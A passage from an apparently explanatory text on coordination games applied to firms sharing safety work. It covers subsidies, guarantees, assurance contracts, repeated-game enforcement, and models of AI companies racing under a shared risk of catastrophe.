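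Masiliūnas tested whether groups stuck in a bad outcome could escape it. Members of six-person groups chose between a safe action that paid 60 and a risky one that paid 100 if enough members chose it and 5 otherwise. He began with a high threshold, and every group ended up playing safe. He then lowered the threshold. Members could see one another's choices only if the person choosing paid to reveal them. Half the groups switched to the risky action when revealing a choice was cheap, but none did when it was expensive. The groups that switched kept choosing the risky action even after he raised the threshold to its original level, so a temporary improvement in conditions can have a lasting effect.

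The players who started the recovery seem to have been trying to teach the others. Players revealed risky choices much more often than safe ones. When revealing cost little, those who scored higher on a separate test of planning ahead were more likely to make the risky choice and reveal it. Their attitudes to risk and concern for others had no significant effect on whether they did so.

In the two-firm example, compared with mutual withholding, A loses 5 in each period that it shares alone and gains 4 in each period of mutual sharing. Two periods of mutual sharing therefore more than make up for one period of sharing alone. In a larger group, each firm would prefer another to take the initial loss, so sharing may never start. An easy way for firms to show that they have shared, such as a public register, reduces part of that loss. A firm that goes first should decide beforehand how many periods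 it can sustain sharing alone. If its rivals can see that it is sharing and none has joined by the end of those periods, they may doubt that it will continue, or they may be in the tempting variant.

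## Changing the payoffs with payments, penalties and guarantees

When promises and small first steps aren't enough, a government, an industry body or the firms themselves can change the payoffs. In the two-firm example, paying each sharing firm just over 1.5 makes sharing risk-dominant. A guarantee can do the same without anyone having to pay it.

### What each instrument has to be worth

Suppose a government pays x to any firm that shares, whatever the other firm does. R rises to 10+x and S to 1+x. A firm then gains 2+x by sharing if its rival shares and loses 5−x if its rival withholds, so the critical belief is (5−x)/7. The critical belief falls to one half when x is 1.5, and any larger payment makes mutual sharing risk-dominant. If x is above 5, sharing is dominant, meaning that a firm earns more by sharing whatever its rival does.

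A guarantee pays a firm only if it shares while its rival withholds, so the guarantor pays nothing if both share. The guarantee raises S to 1+x and leaves R at 10, so the critical belief is (5−x)/(7−x), which equals one half when x is 3. The guarantee must be twice the payment because a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to share or withhold expects to collect it only half the time.

A penalty of 3 for withholding when the other firm shares has the same effect. It lowers T from 8 to 5, so a firm that shares gains as much if its rival shares as it loses if its rival withholds. At other sizes, the penalty and the guarantee have different effects. At 2, the penalty lowers the critical belief to 56% and the guarantee lowers it to 60%. At 4, the penalty lowers it to 45% and the guarantee to 33%. A guarantee above 5 makes sharing worthwhile even for a firm that is certain its rival will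 withhold. No penalty of this kind can do that, because it doesn't apply when both firms withhold.

The withholding firm could also compensate the sharing firm directly. A payment of 1.5 is enough because it both lowers T and raises S, and no outcome involves public money. A penalty on all withholding also needs to be only 1.5, but it leaves each firm with 4.5 instead of 6 if both withhold.

| Instrument, worth x | Critical belief | One half when x is | Sharing dominant when x is above | Public cost if both share, at that one-half level |
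|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for sharing | (5−x)/7 | 1.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Guarantee to a firm that shares alone | (5−x)/(7−x) | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Penalty for withholding from a firm that shares | 5/(7+x) | 3 | Never | 0 |
| Compensation from the lone withholder to the lone sharer | (5−x)/7 | 1.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Penalty for any withholding | (5−x)/7 | 1.5 | 5 | 0 |

### When the rival's trust is worth exploiting

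In the tempting variant, where T is 11, a firm gets 1 less by sharing than by withholding when the other firm shares. A guarantee doesn't change that, so mutual sharing is still not an equilibrium. If the guarantee exceeds 5, the game becomes chicken, where one firm shares and the other withholds. The firm that withholds gets 11, and the guarantor has to pay the firm that shares.

Paying each player x to share changes the gain from sharing to x−1 when the other player also shares, and the loss from sharing to 5−x when the other does not. Mutual sharing is therefore an equilibrium when x is at least 1 and risk-dominant when x is above 3. When x is above 5, sharing is each player's better choice whatever the other does.

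| Instrument | Mutual sharing is an equilibrium from | Risk-dominant above | Dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for sharing | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Guarantee to a firm that shares alone | Never | Never | Never |
| Penalty for withholding from a firm that shares | 1 | 6 | Never |
| Compensation from the lone withholder to the lone sharer | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Penalty for any withholding | 1 | 3 | 5 |

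A penalty of 3 for withholding from a firm that shares turns the tempting variant back into the original example. A guarantee of just over 3 then makes sharing risk-dominant. An analyst who can't tell which game the firms are playing should therefore not rely on a guarantee alone.

The government could also pay each sharing firm 4, the value of its benefit to the public. Economists call this a Pigouvian subsidy, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed that people should pay or receive the value of their effects on others. The subsidy would cut the critical belief to 1/7 in the original example and 1/4 in the tempting variant. Mutual withholding would still be an equilibrium, though, which is why Heijmans (2023) argues in *Unraveling Coordination Problems* that simple Pigouvian policies don't solve coordination problems. The public benefit doesn't determine how large a subsidy is needed to overcome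 mistrust. Here, a subsidy of 4 is more than enough to make mutual sharing risk dominant, but with a public benefit of 1, the subsidy would be too small in both games.

### A stake in the rival's profit

Cross-ownership could lower the critical belief to one half. If each firm owned about 27% of the other and its managers maximised the value of everything it owned, they would give the rival's profit the required weight of 3/11. In the tempting variant, mutual sharing becomes an equilibrium at a weight of 1/9 but is risk-dominant only above 3/7, which would require stakes of about 43%. Stakes that large also give rivals a reason to stop competing on price, so competition authorities may not allow them.

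The weight helps even if only one firm has it. If B cares only about itself, A needs a weight of just over 3/4 to make mutual sharing risk-dominant in the original example. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proves that the basin of attraction of cooperation grows with either player's concern for the other, and that enough concern on one side makes cooperation the only stable outcome. In the two-firm example, A would have to value B's profit at more than two and a half times its own to make cooperation the only stable outcome, so the second result has little bearing on firms.

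In one set of experiments, computer programs learned to play a stag hunt by trial and error. With two players, rewarding one for the other's payoff as well as its own worked almost as well as doing this for both. With five players in a star-shaped network, changing the central player's rewards in this way helped. But changing the rewards of several players sometimes made no difference when all five were connected to one another, or when the weakest contribution determined everyone's result.

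### Paying some firms more than others

A government could pay firm A just over 5 to share and pay firm B nothing. A would then share regardless of what it expected B to do, and B, knowing this, would share too, since that earns it 10 instead of 8. A guarantee of just over 5 offered to A alone would have the same effect, and the government would not have to pay it if B shared. *The Global Climate Game* (Heijmans, 2022) proposes a comparable subsidy for climate projects, which corrects for the whole effect of contributors on one another but costs the policymaker nothing in equilibrium.

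Economists call this approach "divide and conquer". Ilya Segal analysed it in 2003 for contracts in which each person's choice affects the others. In Heijmans's description, the planner ranks the players and offers each one enough to make cooperating worthwhile if everyone earlier in the ranking cooperates and nobody later does. In the five-firm example, withholding always pays 6, while sharing pays 10 if at least four firms share and 1 otherwise. The first three firms each need just over 5 to share. The fourth and fifth need nothing, because once three others share, sharing already pays more than withholding. The payments total just over 15 and make cooperation the only equilibrium.

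Winter (2003) shows in *Incentives and Discrimination* that unequal rewards can be the best scheme even for identical workers. Suppose a project has a 25% chance of success if neither of two workers makes an effort, 50% if one does and 100% if both do. Effort costs each worker 1, and the employer pays them only if the project succeeds. If a worker expects the other to do nothing, their own effort raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, so they need a reward of 4 to cover its cost. If they are sure of the other's effort, their own raises the chance by 50 points, and they need only 2. Rewards of just over 4 and 2 therefore guarantee effort from both, whereas equal rewards would have to be just over 4 each. Winter proves that every worker must receive a different reward if and only if each additional worker's effort adds more to the chance of success than the last.

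*Exploring the Effects of Unequal and Secretive Pay* reports an experimental test of Winter's model in which unequal pay, despite the risk of resentment, did not reduce effort and helped subjects coordinate once they had experience. Subjects did make less effort when an employer chose to pay them little, whether or not a colleague received more. Firms in the same market might react differently, since a payment to a rival can help it compete.

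Heijmans reaches the opposite conclusion, that identical players should receive equal payments, none large enough to make cooperation dominant. The results differ because the players can hold different beliefs. Segal and Winter assume that players know the payoffs exactly, so each might be certain that the others will hold back, and the planner has to make cooperation worthwhile for at least one of them even then. Heijmans assumes that players have small private doubts about the payoffs. In his two-player model, a player at the switching point therefore thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or hold back, and one who pays a cost c for a chance of a benefit b needs a subsidy of c−b/2. The two-firm example has the same incentives, with a cost of 5 and a benefit of 7, so the subsidy is 1.5.

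Equal payments are cheaper than divide-and-conquer only if the planner can't charge firms for joining. With equal payments, the five firms need just over 1.4 each, or 7 in total, compared with 15 under divide-and-conquer. But a divide-and-conquer planner could charge the last two firms up to 4 each, since they would know the project will succeed, and this would bring its net cost down to 7 as well. In the two-firm example, charging B up to 2 likewise reduces the cost from 5 to 3.

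Heijmans and Suetens compared the two approaches experimentally in *Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure*, using schemes that cost the same in theory. Subsidies that made the better equilibrium risk-dominant produced more coordination, or the same coordination for less money. This result favours moderate payments to everyone, at least when subjects can't be sure that a heavily subsidised player will act as the theory predicts.

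A moderate subsidy has another advantage if the planner might be wrong about what to encourage. A very large subsidy leads firms to adopt the favoured option even when they can tell from their own information that it is a mistake. Heijmans cites an example from historical research on nuclear power. The US Navy captain Hyman Rickover's early preference for light-water reactors helped them dominate the industry, although later evidence suggests that two alternatives he knew about were better.

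When firms differ, a planner with a limited budget has to decide which to pay. *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (Sákovics and Steiner, 2012) starts with a project that succeeds only if two players both invest. Suppose investing costs each of them 5, and success is worth 6 to one and 10 to the other. Their critical beliefs are 5/6 and 1/2, which add up to more than 1, so investing is not risk-dominant. A subsidy of 2 to the player with less to gain brings the sum down to 1. Subsidizing the other player instead would cost 3.33, because each unit of money lowers that player's critical belief by less.

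In larger groups, Sákovics and Steiner recommend paying players whose participation matters a lot to others but who gain relatively little from others' participation. Shopping malls seem to follow this rule when they give large rent discounts to well-known department stores, which draw in customers for the smaller shops but depend less on those shops. For safety work, the firm to pay might be the one with the best research, because its rivals would learn much from it and it would learn little from them.

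The recommendation depends on everyone choosing at about the same time. In *Who matters in dynamic coordination problems?*, Guimaraes and Jardanovski model agents who can revise their choices at different times. They find that the planner should compensate each agent for its effect on others, and that how often an agent can revise its choice doesn't affect the best subsidy.

### Contracts that bind only if enough firms sign

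An assurance contract commits its signatories only if enough of them sign. Crowdfunding sites apply the same idea by charging backers only if a project reaches its target. Suppose the two firms can each sign a contract to share that takes effect only if both sign. If either refuses, both withhold. If B signs, A gets 10 by signing and 6 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 6 either way. A therefore never does worse by signing, however little it trusts B.

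The contract works in the tempting variant too, because a firm can no longer get 11 by refusing to sign while the other shares. It could still sign and then break the contract, so the penalty for a breach has to be more than 1. Alternatively, a trusted third party could hold both firms' work and release it only when both have delivered, so that neither firm can end up sharing alone.

One weakness is that if a firm is sure its rival will refuse, it loses nothing by refusing too, so the firms might both still refuse. In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to those who signed if too few others do. Suppose the bonus is 0.1. If B refuses, A gets 6.1 by signing and 6 by refusing. If B signs, A still gets 10 by signing and 6 by refusing. Signing is now strictly better in both cases, so both firms sign and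 the organiser pays no bonus.

In larger groups, the contract's quorum matters. In the five-firm example, requiring all five to share removed the temptation to free-ride but took the most trust. A contract with a quorum of five removes the temptation without the need for that trust, because a firm that signs risks nothing if another refuses. However, a single firm can block the agreement out of stubbornness or because its payoffs differ from what the organiser assumed. A quorum of four would prevent that but might let one firm free-ride.

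### Bonuses that end

In the original example, the firms may need payments only until they trust each other. Once A has seen B share often enough to be more than 71% confident that B will share again, A shares without being paid. In the tempting variant, the payments have to continue, because withholding becomes the better choice for both firms as soon as they stop being paid.

In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Jordi Brandts and David Cooper began with a game in which coordinating on high effort brought little benefit, and most groups settled on low effort. Effort rose when they increased the bonus for coordination, but large increases worked no better than small ones. Cutting the bonus again had little effect on groups that had reached higher effort. This suggests that the change itself gave people a reason to try again together, and that a government could start with a modest payment.

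The benefits of a subsidy don't always last after it ends. In *The Role of Subsidies in a Social Network with Interconnected Risk* (2011), Gong, Heal and colleagues paid part of the cost of cooperating for two members of six-person groups, which usually improved coordination and raised total payoffs. After the subsidy ended, cooperation stayed high in most groups whose payoffs depended partly on chance but declined in groups whose payoffs didn't. The researchers suspect that the subsidy had displaced other reasons for cooperating in the groups where cooperation declined. A temporary payment might therefore need to be reinstated.

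A prize for outperforming another group can also raise effort. Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002), in *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, had pairs of seven-person groups play the minimum-effort game, with efforts from 1 to 7. In one version, each member of the group with the higher minimum received a bonus of 100 pesetas, on top of normal earnings of at most 130. Average effort was 4.5, compared with 3.5 in groups that saw each other's results but didn't compete, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. When the losing group earned nothing, average effort was 5.3, and the difference from the groups that didn't compete was clear.

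### When cooperation does harm

These instruments are useful only when cooperation is worth encouraging. It may not be when firms share things that make a dangerous technology arrive sooner, such as computing power or design ideas. If each sharing firm in the two-firm example reduced the public's payoff by 5 instead of raising it by 4, mutual sharing would still give the firms a combined 20, but the total including the public would be only 10, less than the 12 from mutual withholding. A payment or guarantee that helped the firms cooperate would then do harm.

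Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, applies this concern to companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human intellectual work. In the model, cooperation on computing power, data and design raises the value of both companies' projects, so they release sooner and spend less time on safety research. A regulator would arrange this cooperation, charge a fee equal to the expected damage it adds, and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend.

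The chance of a safe release in the model is 1−e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research progresses. Suppose λ is 0.2 a year and τ is five years, so the chance is 63%. If a deal between two companies brings each company's release forward by three months, the chance falls by about 1.8 percentage points. If an unsafe release does damage of 100, the expected harm rises by about 1.8. Kapelko's formula charges the pair about 3.7, because it adds the two companies' accelerations together. That is correct if each release carries its own risk, but it is about double the added harm if the two releases share a single risk of disaster.

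The fee should apply to the deal as a whole, as it does with Kapelko's regulator. Suppose each sharing firm in the two-firm example costs the public 3, so mutual sharing is worth 14 overall, still more than the 12 from withholding. Charging each firm 3 for sharing lowers R to 7, below T, and neither shares. The charge makes each firm count its harm to the public but not the 9 its rival gains when the firm joins it in sharing. If the firms instead negotiate a joint agreement and pay 6 for it, they keep 14 between them and go ahead. If each costs the public 5, the fee of 10 exceeds their joint gain of 8, and they withhold, as they should.

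The fee also has to be lower than what companies would spend arranging a deal themselves, or they will bypass the regulator. Kapelko expects the fee to meet this condition easily, because finding complementary assets, drafting contracts and checking compliance are expensive. But the fee could still be higher, because it depends on the danger to the public rather than on the companies' legal and search costs. The regulator can also exclude companies that bypass it from later deals.

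Even a perfectly calculated fee helps only if the research it pays for reduces the danger. Kapelko warns that some alignment research also makes AI systems more capable and so speeds up the race. If the share of spending that goes to such research passes a critical level, the scheme fails however many deals are made. In a stricter version of the model, any share above zero means that adding enough deals eventually does more harm than good. The paper is theoretical and presents no data, and nobody can reliably measure several of its quantities, including the damage itself. It does give a reason to ask what companies are sharing before helping them share more.

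### Who pays, and who believes it

The public gains 8 if both firms share safety work. Paying each firm 1.5 costs taxpayers 3, so they still gain more than they spend. The same is true in the tempting variant, where paying each firm 3 costs 6. Making sharing the dominant strategy costs taxpayers over 10, more than they gain, but it can still be worthwhile for society once the firms' own gains are counted.

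The firms could provide the money themselves. For example, A could make a binding offer to pay B just over 3 if B shares and A withholds. A's T would fall below 5 and B's S would rise above 4, making mutual sharing risk-dominant. The offer also overcomes Aumann's objection that a firm planning to withhold would promise to share anyway. When withholding, A would now get less than 5 if B shared and 6 if B didn't, so it would have no reason to encourage B to share.

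An unconditional gift wouldn't have this effect, because B keeps the gift whatever B does. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) prove in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that self-interested players never make such gifts in equilibrium when a game is played once. In their simulations, however, computer programs more often learned to cooperate when they could give each other gifts while learning, although they stopped giving once they had learned to cooperate.

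Penalties and guarantees also work only if someone can establish who shared. If investigators can prove only 30% of cases of withholding, the fine has to be 10 to have the same average effect as a certain penalty of 3. False accusations further weaken the incentive to share. If investigators catch 40% of firms that withhold from a sharer but also fine 10% of firms that shared, the fine again has to be 10, because sharing lowers a firm's chance of being fined by only 30 percentage points. A very large fine might also bankrupt a firm before it could pay.

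A guarantee has the opposite problem, because a firm must prove that it shared before it can collect. If its rival withheld, a firm could hand over worthless material, keep its 6 and collect another 3. The guarantor therefore needs experts who can judge the material, and firms must be willing to show it to them.

Both firms also have to believe the guarantor. If A thinks there is only a 50% chance the guarantor will pay, it needs a promise of 6 to get the effect of 3. If B hasn't heard of the guarantee, or doubts it completely, B's critical belief stays at 5/7 and mutual sharing is still not risk-dominant, even if A believes the guarantor. The equal subsidies that Heijmans recommends likewise require every player to know what the others have been offered. A guarantor should therefore announce its terms publicly and set the money aside where both firms can see it, especially since a guarantee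 that works produces no record of payment.

Transparency doesn't fully solve the problem of trust. Kapelko notes that companies might keep dealing with a regulator that had openly broken its own rules, because each would still profit from the deals it arranged. Firms would have to rely less on the regulator's good faith if an independent trustee or court had the power to release the money for a guarantee or fine.

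## Enforcing cooperation through repeated dealing

Fines and guarantees need an outsider who can establish which firms shared. Two firms that expect to keep dealing with each other can partly enforce sharing themselves, because each can stop sharing if the other stops. This threat can turn the tempting variant into a stag hunt.

### How the future changes the game

Suppose the firms play the tempting variant once every period, with no fixed end, and each learns afterwards what the other did. The discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth to a firm now. It depends on the firm's patience and on the chance that the dealings will continue. A firm that values next period's money at 95% of today's, and sees an 80% chance of still dealing with its rival then, has a δ of 0.76.

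Suppose also that B shares until A withholds, and from then on withholds for good. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. By withholding, A gains 1 now (11 instead of 10) and loses 4 in every later period (6 instead of 10). Those later losses are worth 4δ/(1−δ) today, so sharing is at least as good when

4δ/(1−δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.2

If δ is at least 0.2, it is therefore an equilibrium for both firms to use grim trigger. But it is also an equilibrium for both to withhold in every period, and A may not know which of the two strategies B has chosen. If A tries grim trigger against a rival that always withholds, it loses 5 in the first period and then withholds too. If p is the probability that B uses grim trigger, A should use it when

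p × [4δ/(1−δ) − 1] ≥ (1−p) × 5

which gives a critical belief of (5−5δ)/4. The choice between the two strategies is a stag hunt, with its own R, T, P and S. The table gives these as averages per period, with less weight on later periods:

| δ | R | T | P | S | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one period only) | 10 | 11 | 6 | 1 | None |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 75% |
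| 0.6 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 12.5% |

Cooperation is possible when δ is above 0.2, but it is fragile until δ reaches 0.6, where sharing becomes risk-dominant. At δ=0.3, for example, a firm will share only if it is at least 87.5% confident that its rival will cooperate. A rumour that lowers its confidence from 90% to 85% would therefore stop it from sharing, even if payoffs and patience stay the same.

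Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, developed this measure of the risk of cooperation, which compares cooperating with the safe choice of always defecting. An earlier version of the paper (Spagnolo and Blonski) points out that the usual models of collusion ignore what a player gets when cheated. In the tempting variant, that payoff, S, doesn't appear in the condition for equilibrium. If S fell from 1 to −9, the equilibrium threshold would still be δ=0.2, but sharing would be risk-dominant only from δ=0.8. Neither condition includes the public's gain of 4 from each firm that shares.

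Blonski and Spagnolo also showed that if any cooperative strategy passes the 50:50 test against always defecting, grim trigger does. Comparing these two strategies is therefore enough to tell whether any cooperative strategy passes, even though there are infinitely many others. Grim trigger is the least risky way to try cooperating because, against a player who always defects, it loses only once.

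### What experienced players do

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested the measure on 266 New York University students. After each round, a computer ended the game with a fixed probability, so the chance of another round served as δ. Each student played between 23 and 77 of these repeated games, with a newly drawn partner each time. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12, while R and δ varied between sessions. The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated in the first round of a game, averaged over all games, with the critical belief in brackets:

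| | R=32 | R=40 | R=48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ=1/2** | 10 (none) | 19 (72) | 39 (38) |
| **δ=3/4** | 26 (81) | 61 (27) | 85 (16) |

Cooperation was lower where the critical belief was higher, except for one pair. The differences grew with experience. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, it fell from 29% in the early games to 5.5% after 110 rounds. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, it fell from 31% to 22%, and where it was risk-dominant, it rose from 47% to 71%. Even where it was risk-dominant, cooperation was lower in the last game than in the first in three of the nine sessions.

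Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found the same pattern in pooled data on 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. By the seventh repeated game, 56% cooperated in the first round when cooperation was risk-dominant and 16% when it was not. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, subjects cooperated about as rarely as people who play a prisoner's dilemma only once. The prospect of future dealings may therefore do little to help the two firms cooperate in the range from 0.2 to 0.6.

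A δ above 0.6 doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In two of the pooled experiments, δ was 0.875 and cooperation was risk-dominant, but 86% cooperated in the first and about a third in the second. The critical belief was roughly 5% in the first and 35% in the second, because a lone cooperator lost far more in the second.

These results come from people who had already played several repeated games, whereas two firms may be entering their first such relationship. If the survey's estimates apply to the tempting variant, about 51% of newcomers would share in the first period at δ=0.4 and 60% at δ=0.9. By the fifteenth repeated game, the figures would be 35% and 76%. A high δ is therefore a weaker reason to expect inexperienced firms to share. But experience with other partners may carry over. In the 2011 experiment, students whose previous partner had begun by cooperating were more likely to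 cooperate at the start of the next game.

### Larger groups

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) examined whether the critical belief also predicts cooperation in larger groups. University of Pittsburgh students played 20 repeated games with δ=3/4. Each player got $20 if everyone cooperated and $11 if everyone held back, and cooperating earned a player either $9 or $1 less than holding back. If even one player held back, none of the others got the $20.

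Group size should matter if players treat the others' choices as independent, but not if they expect the others to move as a bloc. The researchers chose the costs and group sizes so that two pairs of treatments had equal critical beliefs under independence:

| Players | Cost of cooperating | Critical belief about each other player | Cooperated in the first round | Cooperated in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
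| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79% | 41% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 36% | 18% |

(The percentages cover the last five games.)

With the cost at $9, going from two players to four almost eliminated cooperation, which rules out the idea that players think of the others as a bloc. The critical belief better predicted whether cooperation would last than whether people would attempt it. Groups of four facing the low cost tried to cooperate much more often than pairs facing the high cost, but both ended up cooperating at similar rates. In the ten-player games, over a third of players began by cooperating, yet no group had a round in which everyone cooperated. Counting how many firms join an agreement can therefore make cooperation look more successful than it is.

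In the tempting variant with δ=0.9, a firm with a single partner needs to be only 12.5% confident that the partner will share. If five firms must all share for any of them to benefit, and their choices are independent, each firm needs to be 59% confident that each of the others will share.

Cooperation may not fall immediately when a group grows. When Vespa and colleagues moved subjects from pairs to groups of four after ten games, with the cost at $9, first-round cooperation rose from 53% to 60%, then fell to 17% by the twentieth game. Among subjects who moved from groups of four to pairs, it rose from 18% to 60% at once and stayed there.

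In groups of four with the high cost, free-form chat before each game raised first-round cooperation from 3.5% to 99% and later cooperation from 0.6% to 81%. But when δ was 1/2, which made cooperation barely an equilibrium, later cooperation was 4% even with chat.

A later version of the study, by Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, required only two of the four players to cooperate. The theory predicted less cooperation, because players had to guess which two would make the effort, and the results broadly matched that prediction. The researchers also reproduced their main findings with the kind of learning algorithms companies use to set prices.

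### Withholding that goes unnoticed

The analysis so far assumes that each firm learns at the end of every period whether the other shared. If finding out takes L periods instead, a firm that withholds gets 11 for L periods before its payoff falls to 6. Grim trigger is then an equilibrium only if δ^L, the value today of a payoff of 1 received L periods from now, is at least 0.2. At δ=0.9, the condition holds for delays of up to about 15 periods.

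A long delay also hurts the firm that shares, because it gets 1 in each period until it finds out. The critical belief becomes (5−5δ^L)/4, so sharing is risk-dominant only if δ^L is at least 0.6. At δ=0.9, that allows only four periods:

| δ | Longest delay at which sharing is an equilibrium | Longest delay at which sharing is risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 periods | 1 period |
| 0.8 | 7 periods | 2 periods |
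| 0.9 | 15 periods | 4 periods |
| 0.95 | 31 periods | 9 periods |

An inspection scheme that takes ten periods to uncover a breach could therefore seem adequate at δ=0.9 and still require each firm to be over 80% confident that the other will cooperate. This assumes that a firm can't tell from its own results that its rival is cheating, which is plausible when the benefits of safety work are slow to appear or hard to trace. Detection is too slow if breaches come to light long after they begin, or only through an accident or a departing employee.

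### False alarms and forgiveness

A firm may also seem to have withheld when it hasn't. Suppose there is a 10% chance each period that a public audit wrongly accuses one of the firms. Under grim trigger, sharing then lasts ten periods on average and never resumes. The accusations have the same effect on incentives as lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.81, so the critical belief rises only from 12.5% to about 24%. The lost sharing does more harm, since each firm's average payoff falls from 10 to 8.1 and the public loses 8 in every period after the breakdown. Aoyagi and Fréchette found in a 2009 experiment that cooperation rose as the public signal about players' actions became more accurate.

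Permanent punishment is a poor rule where mistakes happen. Dal Bó and Pujals (2020), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, study patient players who occasionally make mistakes, in a population where successful strategies spread. They prove that no strategy in their robust class is unforgiving.

Tit for tat, which shares first and then copies the other's last move, is milder. In the 2011 experiment, tit for tat and always defecting together accounted for about 80% of the experienced students' play. But if both firms use tit for tat and an audit wrongly accuses B, A withholds in the next period, B withholds in reply, and they keep alternating. Each gets 11 and 1 in turn, an average of 6, which is no better than never sharing. Each firm claims to be responding to the other's breach. In *It's Payback time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalyse an experiment in which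 chance sometimes altered players' moves, and argue that a strategy similar to tit for tat, but sustainable in equilibrium, explains much of what the players did.

When B really does cheat, A is tempted to forgive at once, because each firm would get 10 by making up and only 6 if the threat were carried out. If B expects A to forgive, it can withhold, collect 11, apologise and do it again. If a firm repeatedly cheats and apologises without losing access to the other firm's work, the threat has become empty.

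A firm could instead punish for a fixed time and then start sharing again. At δ=0.9, one period of punishment is enough to deter cheating, because the cheater gains 1 but loses 3.6 in present value. But a firm that punishes for only one period loses 5 every other period to a rival that always withholds, which raises the critical belief from 12.5% to 66%. Punishing for two periods lowers it to 46%.

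Forgiveness works better if the cheater must first make amends. Suppose that after B cheats, B must share for one period while A withholds, and then both resume sharing. A gets 11 during that period, so it has no reason to let B off early. B gets only 1, but accepts if δ is at least 5/9, because refusing would postpone the return to 10. A rival that always withholds never makes amends, so A loses 5 to it only once and the critical belief stays at 12.5%. But A gains 1 whenever B has to make amends, which gives A a motive to accuse B falsely, so somebody else should judge whether B cheated.

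### When the relationship has an end

If both firms know that the tenth period will be the last, each withholds in that period because neither can be punished later. Sharing in the ninth period then earns no reward in the tenth, so they withhold in the ninth as well, and by the same reasoning in every earlier period. This does not apply to the original two-firm example, where T is 8, because mutual sharing is an equilibrium there even in the last period.

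When a repeated game has a known end, people don't reason all the way back from the last round. Cooperation typically collapses only near the end, although backward induction predicts none at all. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reviewed experiments on such games and found that initial cooperation depends on the payoffs and length of the game, partly through the critical belief.

A prize so large that a firm no longer needs the relationship has a similar effect. At δ=0.9, sharing forever is worth 100, while withholding once and getting 6 in every later round is worth 65. A firm will therefore stop sharing if withholding at the right moment brings an extra prize worth more than 35, such as a decisive lead in a development race. Faster detection doesn't help, because the firm no longer cares about being caught.

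Some of the threat remains if firms don't know when the relationship will end. If an outside event ends it with probability h each period, a δ of 0.9 becomes 0.9(1−h). Sharing stops being risk-dominant once h exceeds 1/3, but it remains an equilibrium until h exceeds 7/9. Firms that expect an end may keep sharing routine results but withhold their newest work, or refuse to commit beyond a certain date. They could agree in advance to split the prize, but once one firm won it, only an enforceable contract would make the winner pay.

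## Firms racing under a shared risk of disaster

Two firms developing a dangerous technology may have a reason to hold back even if neither threatens to punish the other, because a disaster could end both firms' profits. After several heads of AI companies called for slower development, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when that reason is strong enough to slow firms that care only about profit. Their model is a stag hunt when the risk is in a middle range.

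### Speed, profit and safety

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is above the safety threshold, and it then arrives at a rate λ, called the hazard. A hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time.

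A firm's profit at any moment is e^(αA−βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's, so its profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

In an example with α=2, β=1, g=1/2 and a discount rate r of 3, both firms start level at the safety threshold with profits of 1. If both advance at the speed of safety, there is no danger and their profits grow at g(α−β)=0.5, so advancing safely is worth 1/(3−0.5)=0.4 to each firm. If both race, profits grow at 1, but the hazard works like extra discounting. At a constant hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 1/(3−1+0.9)≈0.345 to each firm.

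The hazard may also rise as the firms move further above safety. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

The paper compares two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always goes at full speed. A pacing firm races to catch up when it is behind, and when it leads, it waits for the other firm if waiting is worthwhile. Pacing firms that are level with each other advance only as fast as safety does. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they race because they would lose too much by waiting.

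### Three regions of risk

Two cutoffs determine which strategies are equilibria. The lower one, (1−g)(α−β), is the extra profit growth that the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the effective hazard is below it, both prefer racing. The upper one, (1−g)α, is the growth that a leader gives up by slowing to the speed of safety while its rival races. If the effective hazard is above it, the leader gains by slowing for a while even though its rival won't. In the example the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

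| Effective hazard | Value to each firm if both race | Value to each firm if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

At 0.9, both firms prefer to pace, but a firm that is certain its rival will always race should race too. At 0.3, both prefer to race, so the game is a deadlock and trusting each other wouldn't change what they do.

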